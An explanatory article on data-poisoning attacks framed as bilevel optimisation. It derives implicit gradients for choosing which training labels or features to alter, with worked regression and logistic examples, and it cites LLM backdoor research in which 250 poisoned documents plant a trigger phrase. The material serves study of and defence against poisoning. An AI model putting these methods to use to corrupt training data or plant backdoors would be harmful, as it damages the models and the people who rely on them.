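# Data poisoning by bilevel optimisation and implicit differentiation, from Mei and Zhu to modern neural networks

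## Training, labels and data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A spammer, for instance, may have no access to a mail filter's code but can still influence the filter by sending mail, because it keeps learning from the mail that arrives. The first known attack dates from 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. For some years afterwards, attackers relied mostly on rules of thumb. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treated the choice of poison as an optimisation problem and solved it with calculus. Two years later Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, reached the same derivative using influence functions, a tool from classical statistics,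 and used it to attack a neural network.

### Training as minimisation

A training set consists of n examples. Each example pairs an input x (an image, an email, a row of measurements) with a label y, the answer that the model ought to give. The model itself is a formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function L measures how far the model's answer on one example lies from the label, and training searches for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

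θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ), where zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ)

The hat in θ̂ marks the parameters at the end of training. For example, suppose the model predicts y as θx, the loss is half the squared error, ½(θx − y)², and there are two training examples: x = 1 with label 2, and x = 2 with label 2. A slope of 2 fits the first example exactly, and a slope of 1 fits the second. The average loss is smallest between these slopes, at θ̂ = 1.2.

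The gradient consists of the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. In the example it equals 2.5θ − 3. At θ = 0 it is −3, so the loss falls as θ rises. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.2, θ moves from 0 to 0.6, then to 0.9, then to 1.05, halving its distance from 1.2 each time. At θ = 1.2 the gradient is zero, and the attacks of Mei and Zhu and of Koh and Liang start from this zero-gradient condition.

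The Hessian collects the loss's second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. Here it is the single number 2.5. For a model with p parameters it is a p-by-p matrix, which quickly becomes unwieldy as p grows. The image classifier trained in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) has 1.97 million parameters, which is small for a neural network, but its Hessian would have nearly four trillion entries.

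A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as in a bowl. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, so training that reaches a minimum always reaches the same one, wherever it started. The usual losses for linear and logistic regression are convex, but those of neural networks are not, and two training runs from different random starting points generally end with different parameters. Mei and Zhu require the learner (the training procedure under attack) to be convex. Koh and Liang assume strict convexity in their derivation and then examine what happens without it.

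Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters, usually to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. Adding ½λθ² to the average loss above, with λ = 0.5, lowers the fitted slope from 1.2 to 1 and raises the Hessian from 2.5 to 3. Koh and Liang include any such penalty in L, which keeps the formulas short.

### Hard labels, real-valued targets and soft labels

In regression, the label is a real number, such as a price or a temperature. In classification, an ordinary, or hard, label names exactly one class from a fixed list. Software usually stores a hard label as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the named class and a 0 for each of the others. A soft label spreads the weight over several classes. *GovRelBench* (2025) gives the example of 0.7 for class A and 0.3 for class B.

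Soft labels commonly come from knowledge distillation, where the probabilities that one model outputs become the labels for training another, and from disagreement among human annotators. *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025) models every human-given hard label as a single random draw from an underlying soft one. Training on the full distribution of annotators' labels seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), classifiers for a difficult set of small photographs reached 78.1% accuracy with soft labels and 78.5% with hard ones, a difference well within the noise. The models with soft labels could also train for longer before they began to overfit.

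An attacker can use derivatives to choose a change to a label only if the label can change by small amounts. A real-valued target can move from 2 to 2.01, but a hard label can only switch from one class to another, so the loss has no derivative with respect to it. A soft label divides its weight among the classes, and the usual classification loss varies smoothly with those weights. That loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class, or, for a soft label, the average of this quantity over the classes, weighted by the label. If a model gives class A a probability of 0.9 and class B a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11 when the label is A, 2.30 when it is B, and 0.76 when it puts 0.7 of its weight on A and 0.3 on B. The loss rises linearly as weight moves from A to B. An attacker can therefore compute a slope with respect to a soft label even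 when the final attack must use hard ones, though a favourable slope does not guarantee that switching the hard label will help the attack. Mei and Zhu covered real-valued targets and left changes to class labels for future work.

### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes data poisoning from the better-known evasion attack by the stage at which the attacker acts. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model without changing the model's parameters. For example, a few marks on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, and training on that data changes the parameters. The damage appears later, possibly on inputs that the attacker never altered.

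In the two-example fit, raising the second label from 2 to 3 moves the slope from 1.2 to 1.6, which changes every later prediction. Poisoning attacks also take more computation to plan than evasion attacks. An evasion attacker can test a candidate input by running the model once, while a poisoning attacker has to know which model would result from training on the altered data.

There are few documented cases of data poisoning outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016; campaigns that sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter; and a flood of near-identical ransomware samples that led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that ransomware family. All these systems kept training on data from the public. The attackers could observe a released model and then send it data, which is much easier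 than tampering with a dataset before a single, closed training run.

### What an attacker can change

Mei and Zhu's attacker may alter the features or labels of existing examples or add new examples, subject to a budget, such as a limit of B items or a penalty that grows with the size of the changes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses much the same scheme, with one bound on changes to features and another on changes to labels. Setting the label bound to zero gives a clean-label attack, while setting the feature bound to zero gives label flipping. A more powerful attacker may replace examples outright.

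Which of these is realistic depends on who labels the data. A malware author can submit files to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus engines assign the labels, so the author can manipulate only the inputs. A dishonest annotator controls the labels but not the images. In language model pretraining, the "label" at each point in a text is the next word or word fragment, so whoever writes a document supplies both the inputs and the labels.

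The attacker's budget can be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents designed to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Stating the budget as a percentage of the data, as earlier work usually did, can therefore overstate what an attacker of a large model needs.

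### What an attacker may want

Indiscriminate poisoning, called an availability attack in security, aims to make a model perform badly on everything. In an early example from 2008, a spam filter trained on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail began to block legitimate mail too. Such attacks tend to be noticeable because they lower the model's ordinary accuracy.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged, which makes it much harder to notice. An attacker who controls the labels can do this almost trivially by inserting several copies of something like the target under the wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues point out that researchers have therefore mostly studied targeted attacks in which the labels must stay correct.

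A backdoor attack makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or the phrase in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The attacker needs access both during training, to plant the association, and afterwards, to present the trigger.

Mei and Zhu mostly work with a more abstract goal, in which the attacker wants training to end as close as possible to a chosen set of parameters θ*. This makes the mathematics simpler, though few real attackers would describe their aims that way. An attacker who can steer a model to chosen parameters can also obtain whatever behaviour those parameters produce. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), adds further aims, including widening the gap in how a model treats demographic groups and making the model easier to fool at test time.

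These goals differ greatly in practice but have the same mathematical form. For each, the attacker can compute a number from the trained model that gets smaller as the attack succeeds: the loss on one input under the wrong label, the negative of the average test loss, or the distance from θ*. The attacker's objective A is that number plus any penalty for the changes made.

### What an attacker may know

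In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the settings of the training procedure. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes the attacker also knows the parameter values at every step of training. Mei and Zhu acknowledge that full knowledge of the learning algorithm is a strong assumption, but defend it as a starting point. Another reason to assume full knowledge is that a system that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less.

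Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data so that a given learner ends up with a given model, and poisoning is its hostile case. An attacker who does not know the strength of the learner's regularisation, λ, cannot hit the target model exactly. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a small calculation. Suppose that the learner fits a slope to a single example at x = 1, and that the attacker wants the slope to be 2. For plain least squares, the right label is 2. If the learner also applies a ridge penalty with λ = 0.5, the label 2 produces a slope of only 1.33, and the attacker has to supply 3 instead. In general, the attacker must add λθ*/x to the label, where θ* is the target slope.

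An attacker with less information can train a surrogate model on similar data to stand in for the target, then craft the poison against the surrogate. The poison sometimes works on the target too. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the surrogate is.

### The cost of trying changes one at a time

The obvious way to judge a change to the data is to make it, retrain and look at A, but even a white-box attacker would find it impractical to test every possible change this way. Jordan's method is an unusually favourable case. It trains a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one graphics processor. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and each could be given any of nine wrong labels, so there are 450,000 ways to flip a single label.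 Trying them all would take about 17 days. There are about a hundred billion ways to flip two labels, and trying all of those would take more than ten thousand years.

Accuracy varies by chance from run to run, so testing the effect of a flipped label takes more than the single run those figures assume. Jordan estimates that confirming a difference of 0.02 percentage points takes about 133 runs. Flipping one label in 50,000 would rarely change overall accuracy by that much. Researchers have occasionally used brute force, and Jordan cites a study that trained three million networks to learn how a model's outputs depend on which examples it was trained on. This approach is barely feasible for large language models. Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the largest of its kind at the time, comprised 72 pretraining runs.

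Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, point out that n candidate examples can form 2ⁿ training sets. For CIFAR-10, that number has over 15,000 digits. Instead of trying options, they follow a gradient, as ordinary training does. They use the term metagradient for the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to any input to training. The CIFAR-10 labels, written as soft labels, are 500,000 numbers. Nudging each one and retraining would take 500,000 runs, whereas a metagradient gives all 500,000 slopes at once. An attacker can then concentrate limited changes on the labels with the steepest slopes.

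In the two-example fit, a formula gives those slopes directly. Without regularisation the fitted slope is (y₁ + 2y₂)/5, so each unit added to the first label raises it by 0.2 and each unit added to the second raises it by 0.4. An attacker who can change only one label therefore has more effect by changing the second than by changing the first by the same amount. A neural network has no such formula for its parameters, which are the output of a long computation, so the attacker needs some way to "differentiate through the training", in Koh and Liang's phrase.

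## Poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another

Before differentiating through training, an attacker must state exactly what to minimise and what to hold fixed. Mei and Zhu's statement of the problem starts from the original training set D₀, the altered set D that the attacker puts in its place, and the parameters θ̂(D) that the learner obtains by training on D.

### Risk, effort and the permitted datasets

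The attacker's risk R is a function of the trained model, and it falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker's effort E charges for the difference between D and D₀, for instance by adding up the squared changes, because large changes attract attention. The permitted set contains every dataset that the attacker is able to produce. It might consist of all datasets that differ from D₀ in at most B examples, or all those with the original inputs and different labels. The attack is then:

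choose a permitted D that minimises A = R(θ̂(D)) + E(D, D₀)

subject to θ̂(D) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) over the examples zᵢ in D

The first line is the attacker's problem, called the outer or upper-level problem. The second is the learner's problem, called the inner or lower-level problem. The learner trains as usual, unaware that the data has been changed. Together the two form a bilevel problem. The attacker can influence θ̂ only through the data, so the learner's minimisation appears as a constraint.

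The two-example fit is small enough to solve by hand. Its inputs are 1 and 2, both labels are 2, and the fitted slope is 1.2. Suppose that the attacker wants a slope of 2, can change only the second label, by an amount δ, and pays an effort of ½cδ². The inner problem has the solution θ̂ = 1.2 + 0.4δ, so

A = ½(0.4δ − 0.8)² + ½cδ²

which is smallest at δ = 0.32/(0.16 + c). If changes are free (c = 0), the attacker raises the label from 2 to 4 and gets a slope of exactly 2. At c = 0.16 the attacker stops at a label of 3 and settles for a slope of 1.6.

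Zhu and colleagues give two alternatives for an attacker who doesn't assign a penalty to each change: minimise the effort while keeping the risk below a threshold, or minimise the risk while keeping the effort within a budget. The second suits an attacker with a fixed number of fake accounts. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses it for an attack on regression, in which the attacker shifts the labels of real data points within a total budget.

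### Three attacks from one template

Changing R changes the attack and leaves everything else in place:

- To push the parameters to a target θ*: R = ½‖θ̂ − θ*‖²
- To raise the loss on one test example: R = −L(z_test, θ̂)
- To raise the average loss: R = −(1/m) Σₖ L(zₖ, θ̂), over m clean examples

The minus signs are there because the attacker minimises. Raising the loss on a test example makes the model wrong about it, without specifying which wrong answer it gives. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can instead minimise the loss on that input with that answer as the label. For a backdoor, the average is over inputs that carry the trigger, each paired with the label the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses a bilevel template of this kind to describe optimised attacks.

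### Where the formulation came from

The third attack is the oldest. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added a single point to the training data of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. They copied a point from one class, gave it the other class's label and moved it step by step in the direction that most increased the loss on a separate validation set. After each step they updated the classifier and recomputed the direction. To find the direction, they required the classifier's optimality conditions to keep holding as the point moved, an idea that Mei and Zhu later generalised.

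Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Much of that increase came from the optimisation, since the mislabelled copy did far less damage before the optimisation altered it. The final images also show how the attack worked. The foot of a 7, labelled as a 1, straightened until it began to look like a 1. However, one image was about 1% of this small training set, and results varied a good deal between random draws of the data.

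Mei and Zhu describe this earlier attack as greedy because it changes one point at a time. Their version can alter the whole training set at once, weighs the damage against the effort, and applies to a broad family of learners. The rest of the idea came from machine teaching, where a well-chosen training set can be very small. According to Zhu and colleagues, a learner locating a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 needs around 1,000 randomly drawn examples, or about ten if it can choose its own queries and halve the interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, placed close together on either side of it.

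Before 2015, researchers could solve the teacher's problem only for a few special kinds of model. The bilevel formulation extended machine teaching as much as the study of poisoning.

### What the attacker has to know

The inner problem contains the learner's loss function, regularisation and training data, so an attacker must know all three to write it down. Mei and Zhu therefore make the strong assumption that their attacker has full knowledge of the learner. Biggio and colleagues make the same assumption and also give their attacker access to the training data, though they consider that access generally unrealistic.

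Knowing the learner's current settings may not be enough for the attacker, because the poison can change them. Many practitioners choose the regularisation strength λ by checking which value works best on held-out data. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) describes an earlier study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues that included this choice in the attacker's problem. In that study, the learner chose a larger λ as the number of poisoned points grew, which pulled the parameters towards zero and partly compensated for the attack. An attacker who treats λ as fixed would therefore overestimate the damage.

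Partial knowledge of the learner is still of some use to an attacker. Zhu and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know λ can send the learner some data and estimate λ from its predictions. If the learner is a complete black box, the attacker has no derivatives and can only submit datasets and observe the results. Some evidence from teaching, rather than attack, also suggests that a rough model of the learner can be enough. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) reports an experiment in which people learned to sort items into two categories and the teacher relied on a simplified psychological model of them. People who trained on the teacher's examples scored 72.5% on a test, against 69.8% for those who trained on random ones. The gain is small, but no psychological model describes a person nearly as exactly as a formula describes logistic regression.

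### Why the problem is hard

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, a result that *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) credits to Jeroslow. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) show in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that the problem is harder still when both levels are polynomials, lying one level above NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

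At least one form of poisoning is computationally hard, which general results about bilevel problems don't establish. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether an attacker can change a linear classifier's prediction on one target input by altering fewer than k training labels. The hard part is finding a classifier that gives the wanted prediction and contradicts fewer than k of the training labels. Once an attacker has a classifier that gives that prediction, it is easy to count the labels it contradicts.

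Mei and Zhu avoid this difficulty by allowing only continuous changes, but A can still have several separate low points even when training itself is convex. The two-example fit shows how. Suppose that the attacker now wants to raise the average loss on the two original examples, again by moving the second label, and pays nothing for effort. At a slope of 1.2 that loss is 0.2, and in general it is

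0.2 + 1.25(θ̂ − 1.2)² = 0.2 + 0.2δ²

The attacker minimises the negative of this, which has its maximum at δ = 0. The gradient there is zero, so an attacker who starts from the clean data and follows the gradient never moves. Suppose the label may rise by at most 1 or fall by at most 1.5. An attacker who first raises it slightly and then follows the gradient ends at δ = 1, where the loss is 0.4 and any small step back weakens the attack. The best attack is at δ = −1.5, where the loss is 0.65.

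An attacker who can change one label can try moving it both up and down, but a thousand labels give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of directions, which is too many to try. Gradient methods can find good attacks without trying them all, but they don't show that those attacks are the best ones. For a defender, the damage they cause is therefore a lower limit on what is possible.

### When several models fit equally well

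So far θ̂(D) has meant a single set of parameters, but several sets may fit the data equally well. Suppose someone enters the input twice by mistake, so that the model predicts y as θ₁x + θ₂x. Any θ₁ and θ₂ that add up to 1.2 now fit the original data equally well. An attacker who wants θ₁ to be 2 may therefore succeed without changing the data, depending on which of these solutions the learner returns.

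On the optimistic reading, the learner breaks ties in the attacker's favour. The attacker then need not change anything, since θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −0.8 is among the best fits. On the pessimistic reading, the learner breaks ties in the way that is worst for the attacker, and no change to the labels is enough, because θ₁ can always be far from 2. Both readings are poor predictions here, because gradient descent starting from zero updates the two copies identically and ends with 0.6 for each.

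Mei and Zhu's formulation is optimistic, since it minimises over D and θ̂ together. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, think this may be reasonable when the learner moves second, because an ordinary learner does not choose its model to thwart the attacker. But it does not choose its model to help the attacker either, so the better argument for optimism is that it shows a defender the most damage that any choice among the tied models could allow. The pessimistic version is also harder to work with. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, gives a one-variable example in which it has no solution, because the outer player can get as close as desired to the best value but never reach it.

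The two readings agree if the learner's problem has only one minimiser. For linear and logistic regression, a ridge penalty, ½λ‖θ‖², guarantees this by making the inner problem strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. In the example above, any such penalty splits the slope equally between the two copies. For neural networks, a ridge penalty does not guarantee a single minimiser.

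### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

A constraint that contains a minimisation is awkward to handle, so Mei and Zhu replace it with equations. When a learner's parameters are unconstrained, the gradient of its training objective is zero at the minimum. In the two-example fit with a variable second label y₂, this condition is 2.5θ − 1 − y₂ = 0. The attacker can then minimise A over y₂ and θ together, subject to this equation instead of the inner minimisation.

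Some learners have constraints; the standard form of a support vector machine has two for every training example. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the zero-gradient rule to these cases. Each constraint has a multiplier, a number that scales the constraint's gradient. At a constrained minimum, the gradient of the loss and the scaled gradients of the constraints sum to zero, and every constraint holds. If each inequality is written as g ≤ 0, its multiplier is also non-negative, and is zero unless g = 0.

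Salas states in a theorem that the single-level problem has the same best solutions as the bilevel problem it replaces if two conditions hold. The inner problem must be convex, and its constraints must satisfy a technical requirement called a constraint qualification.

Convexity matters because the KKT conditions identify flat points, and in a convex problem every flat point is a minimum. The loss (θ² − 1)², which is not convex, has zero gradient at −1, 0 and 1, but 0 is a local maximum. An attacker who solved the single-level problem might plan for a model at θ = 0, which training would almost never reach.

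The constraint qualification rules out constraints written so that their slopes give no useful information. In one of Salas's examples, the outer player minimises (x − 1)² + y², while the inner player minimises x²y subject to y² ≤ 0. Only y = 0 satisfies that constraint, so the right answer is x = 1. But y² has zero slope at y = 0, so it cannot balance the inner objective's slope in y, which is x², and the KKT conditions can hold only at x = 0. This is rarely a problem for the attacks discussed here. Linear and logistic regression usually have no constraints, and a support vector machine's constraints are linear in its parameters, which is enough to satisfy the qualification.

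*Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) explains that the single-level problem left after removing the inner one is generally non-convex, even if every function in the original was convex, partly because its equations multiply the outer player's variables by the inner player's. Such products appear when an attacker changes the features, even for a linear model, because the model multiplies each feature by a parameter. When the attacker changes only the labels of a least-squares fit, the equation, here 2.5θ − 1 − y₂ = 0, is linear in both unknowns, so the attack is an easy convex problem whenever the risk and effort are convex.

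Costa and colleagues tested exact methods on attacks in which the attacker chooses features. The attacker adds points with fixed labels to the training data of a ridge-penalised logistic regression to raise the loss on the clean data. They rewrote the single-level problem so that its only non-convex part was products of two variables, then used a solver that searches for a provably best answer. On eight datasets, the solver found much tighter limits on the damage any such attack could do with the new form than with the standard form in the same time. Proving that a particular attack was the best possible was still difficult.

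Mei and Zhu settle for a local search. They move the data a short way along the gradient of A, bring it back into the permitted set if it has left, retrain the model and repeat. Retraining is ordinary machine learning, but the gradient is harder to obtain because it depends on how θ̂ responds to a change in the data.

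## How a training label's effect on the attacker's objective is computed

The attacker chose A and so has a formula for how it depends on θ̂. The attacker usually has no formula for how θ̂ depends on a label yᵢ, but θ̂ must satisfy a known equation, and differentiating that equation gives the derivative of θ̂ with respect to yᵢ.

### Differentiating the zero-gradient condition

When training ends at a minimum, the mean training gradient is zero:

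(1/n) Σⱼ ∇_θ L(zⱼ, θ̂) = 0

Suppose that the attacker changes yᵢ slightly and the learner retrains. The parameters move, but the equation holds again at the new parameters. The left-hand side is therefore zero for every value of yᵢ, and so its derivative with respect to yᵢ is zero as well. The label enters the left-hand side directly, through the loss on example i, and indirectly, through θ̂, which appears in every term. Differentiating both gives

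(1/n) ∂_y∇_θ L(zᵢ, θ̂) + H dθ̂/dyᵢ = 0

The first term is the push that the new label gives to the gradient while the parameters stay put. The second is the change in the gradient as the parameters move, which involves the Hessian H because H is the derivative of the mean gradient with respect to the parameters. The parameters have to move exactly far enough to cancel the push:

dθ̂/dyᵢ = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∂_y∇_θ L(zᵢ, θ̂)

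The inverse Hessian makes the parameters move furthest in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, since there the rest of the data puts up little resistance. The chain rule then gives the implicit gradient with respect to a label:

dA/dyᵢ = −(1/n) ∇A(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂_y∇_θ L(zᵢ, θ̂)

Here ∇A is the column of derivatives of A with respect to the parameters, and the ᵀ turns it into a row, so the product is a single number.

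If A includes an effort term E that depends on the label, the attacker adds ∂E/∂yᵢ to the derivative. When E is ½c times the squared change in the label, ∂E/∂yᵢ is c times the change so far. This is zero on the clean data, so it doesn't affect the attacker's first step, but it grows as the label moves until it balances the gain from changing the label further.

Mei and Zhu derive a more general version. They stack the gradient condition with the equations for the learner's constraints and multipliers, then differentiate the resulting system with respect to whatever part of the data the attacker controls. Replacing ∂_y with ∂ₓ, for instance, gives the gradient for an example's features. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) combines the label and feature gradients to update each poisoned point's features and label together. It describes itself as the first work on poisoning regression, although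 Mei and Zhu had already attacked a linear regression by changing its training labels. Engstrom and colleagues' term for all of these gradients is metagradients, here in the special case of a learner that stops exactly at a minimum.

### When the derivative exists

The derivation assumed that θ̂ changes smoothly with the label. The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which it does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) states the theorem in full and applies it to training. Suppose that m equations F(y, θ) = 0 in m unknowns θ hold at some point, that F has continuous derivatives, and that the m-by-m matrix ∂F/∂θ is invertible at that point. Then, for every y close enough to the original, the equations have exactly one solution θ near the old one. This solution varies smoothly with y, and its derivative is −(∂F/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂F/∂y. For a learner, F is the mean training gradient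 and ∂F/∂θ is H.

So the training gradient must have continuous derivatives with respect to both the parameters and the label. Squared error and cross-entropy meet this condition when the model is smooth, but the support vector machine's usual loss does not because it has a corner.

The Hessian must also be invertible, which it is not when a linear model has two identical input features and no ridge penalty. A loss can have a single minimum and still fail this condition. For example, ¼θ⁴ − yθ has exactly one minimum for each y, at the cube root of y, but when y = 0 the curvature there is zero and the cube root has infinite slope. Attackers sometimes use a pseudoinverse when the matrix is singular, which gives the smallest least-squares solution. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does this to attack a controller that plans a machine's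 movements by solving an optimisation problem built from recorded measurements. The theorem does not justify this step, but the attacks caused tracking errors about ten times as large as random perturbations did.

The formula predicts how any local minimum with an invertible Hessian moves, even if the loss is not convex. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* calls the belief that such derivatives need a convex loss a prevalent misconception. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² − yθ has minima at −1 and 1 when y = 0. Both have a curvature of 8, and both move to the right at a rate of 1/8 as y increases. Any positive y makes the right-hand minimum the lower one, but a learner that settled at −1 and resumes training from there stays near −1, so the formula still describes its model correctly.

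The guarantee is only local, and the theorem does not give the radius within which it holds. In this example, the left-hand minimum exists until y reaches about 1.54, where its curvature falls to zero and it disappears. Training that starts from it then moves to the right-hand minimum, a jump that cannot be predicted from the derivative at y = 0.

Training must also have converged, because the derivation starts from a training gradient of zero. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) points out that attacks of this kind must therefore train the learner to convergence every time they compute the gradient of the attacker's objective. To reduce this computation, it stops training early and differentiates through the steps taken.

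Constraints on the learner can make the attacker's objective non-differentiable at some points. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, study traffic models that must respect physical limits, such as the shortest and longest green phase of a signal. In their example, the learner picks the smallest θ that is at least x and at least −x, so θ̂ = |x|, and the attacker starts from x = 0 and tries to maximise x + 2θ̂. The objective rises at a rate of 3 if x moves right and at a rate of 1 if x moves left, so Wang and colleagues compute a separate derivative for each direction and choose the best. Their claim that constraints invalidate gradient-based attacks is too strong, because the ordinary derivative exists everywhere except x = 0, where both constraints bind. Mei and Zhu's stacked equations work wherever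 only one constraint binds, and fail where the set of binding constraints changes.

### Squared error, with numbers

Let f(x, θ) be the model's prediction. For the loss ½(f − y)², the gradient with respect to the parameters is (f − y)∇f, and its derivative with respect to the label is −∇f. The two minus signs cancel:

dA/dyᵢ = (1/n) ∇A(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(xᵢ, θ̂)

Take a regression through the origin, f = θx, with inputs 1, 2 and 3, the same numbers as labels, and a ridge penalty ½λθ² with λ = 1/3, so that nλ = 1. Without the penalty the slope would be 1. The penalty pulls it down to θ̂ = 14/15, or 0.933. The Hessian is 14/3 + 1/3 = 5, and ∇f is simply xᵢ, so

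dθ̂/dyᵢ = (1/3) × (1/5) × xᵢ = xᵢ/15

A unit change in the third label therefore moves the slope by 0.2, three times as far as a unit change in the first.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to be wrong at a test input of 2, whose true label is 2. The objective is A = −½(2θ − 2)², and its derivative at θ̂ is 4/15, or 0.267. Multiplying this by xᵢ/15 gives slopes of 0.018, 0.036 and 0.053 for the three labels. All are positive, so the attacker should lower a label, preferably the third, which has the largest slope. Lowering it by 1 should reduce A by 0.053, but retraining shows that A falls by 0.133.

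| Change in y₃ | Change in θ̂ | Predicted change in A | Actual change in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.053 | −0.133 |
| −0.1 | −0.02 | −0.0053 | −0.0061 |
| +0.1 | +0.02 | +0.0053 | +0.0045 |
| +1 | +0.2 | +0.053 | −0.027 |

The error comes from replacing A, which is curved, with its tangent line. The second derivative of A is −4, so the tangent line omits a term of ½ × (−4) × 0.2² = −0.08, which is the whole gap between −0.053 and −0.133. The training step adds no error because, for this learner, θ̂ = (y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃)/15 is linear in the labels, so the derivative gives the exact change in θ̂ for a label change of any size.

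The tangent line is especially inaccurate here because the clean model is almost right at the test point, so the squared error is nearly flat there. In the last row, the change it predicts has the wrong sign. Raising the third label by a third of a unit brings the model's slope to exactly 1 and makes the test prediction perfect. Raising it further overshoots, and by a full unit the test error is larger than the clean model's. An attacker who already knows how far θ̂ will move therefore gets a more accurate result by evaluating A at the new θ̂ than by extrapolating from the slope of A.

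The training step is exact for ordinary least squares and ridge regression. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) note in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that it is also exact for kernel ridge regression, which fits curves but is still linear in its labels. The attacker can use the same kind of formula when the learner adds random noise, for one draw of the noise at a time. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) attacks the features and labels of a ridge regression that adds noise to its training objective to protect the privacy of its training examples. The noise term is a random vector multiplied by the parameters, so it shifts θ̂ but drops out of the second derivatives.

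### Soft labels and cross-entropy

A classifier with a softmax output computes a score fₖ for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities, pₖ = e^fₖ / Σⱼ e^fⱼ. With a soft label that puts weight yᵢₖ on class k, the cross-entropy loss is −Σₖ yᵢₖ log pₖ(xᵢ). Its derivative with respect to yᵢₖ is −log pₖ(xᵢ), so

dA/dyᵢₖ = (1/n) ∇A(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ log pₖ(xᵢ)

An attacker cannot use one of these numbers by itself, because the weights of a label must add up to 1. Any weight that one class gains, another has to lose. Moving a weight δ from class a to class b changes A by approximately

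(δ/n) ∇A(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ [log p_b(xᵢ) − log p_a(xᵢ)]

The term in brackets equals f_b − f_a, because the sum in the softmax is the same for both classes and cancels. The effect of relabelling a cat as a dog therefore depends on how the parameters affect the gap between the dog score and the cat score on that image. Geertsema and Geertsema use scores in their formula instead of log-probabilities, which changes the individual entries but not the effect of any transfer between classes.

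With cross-entropy, the linear estimate of how a label changes the trained parameters is no longer exact, even for the simplest model. Suppose four training examples all have the input 1, three are in class 1 and one is in class 0, and the model has one parameter, θ, and gives class 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^−θ). Training matches that probability to the share of labels in class 1, 0.75, so θ̂ = log 3, or 1.10. The Hessian is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so switching one label from class 1 to class 0 has an estimated effect on θ̂ of −(1/4)/0.1875 = −1.33. Retraining with the new label lowers the probability to 0.5 and θ̂ to 0, a change of −1.10. The training gradient is still linear in the label but not in θ, so the curvature changes as θ moves.

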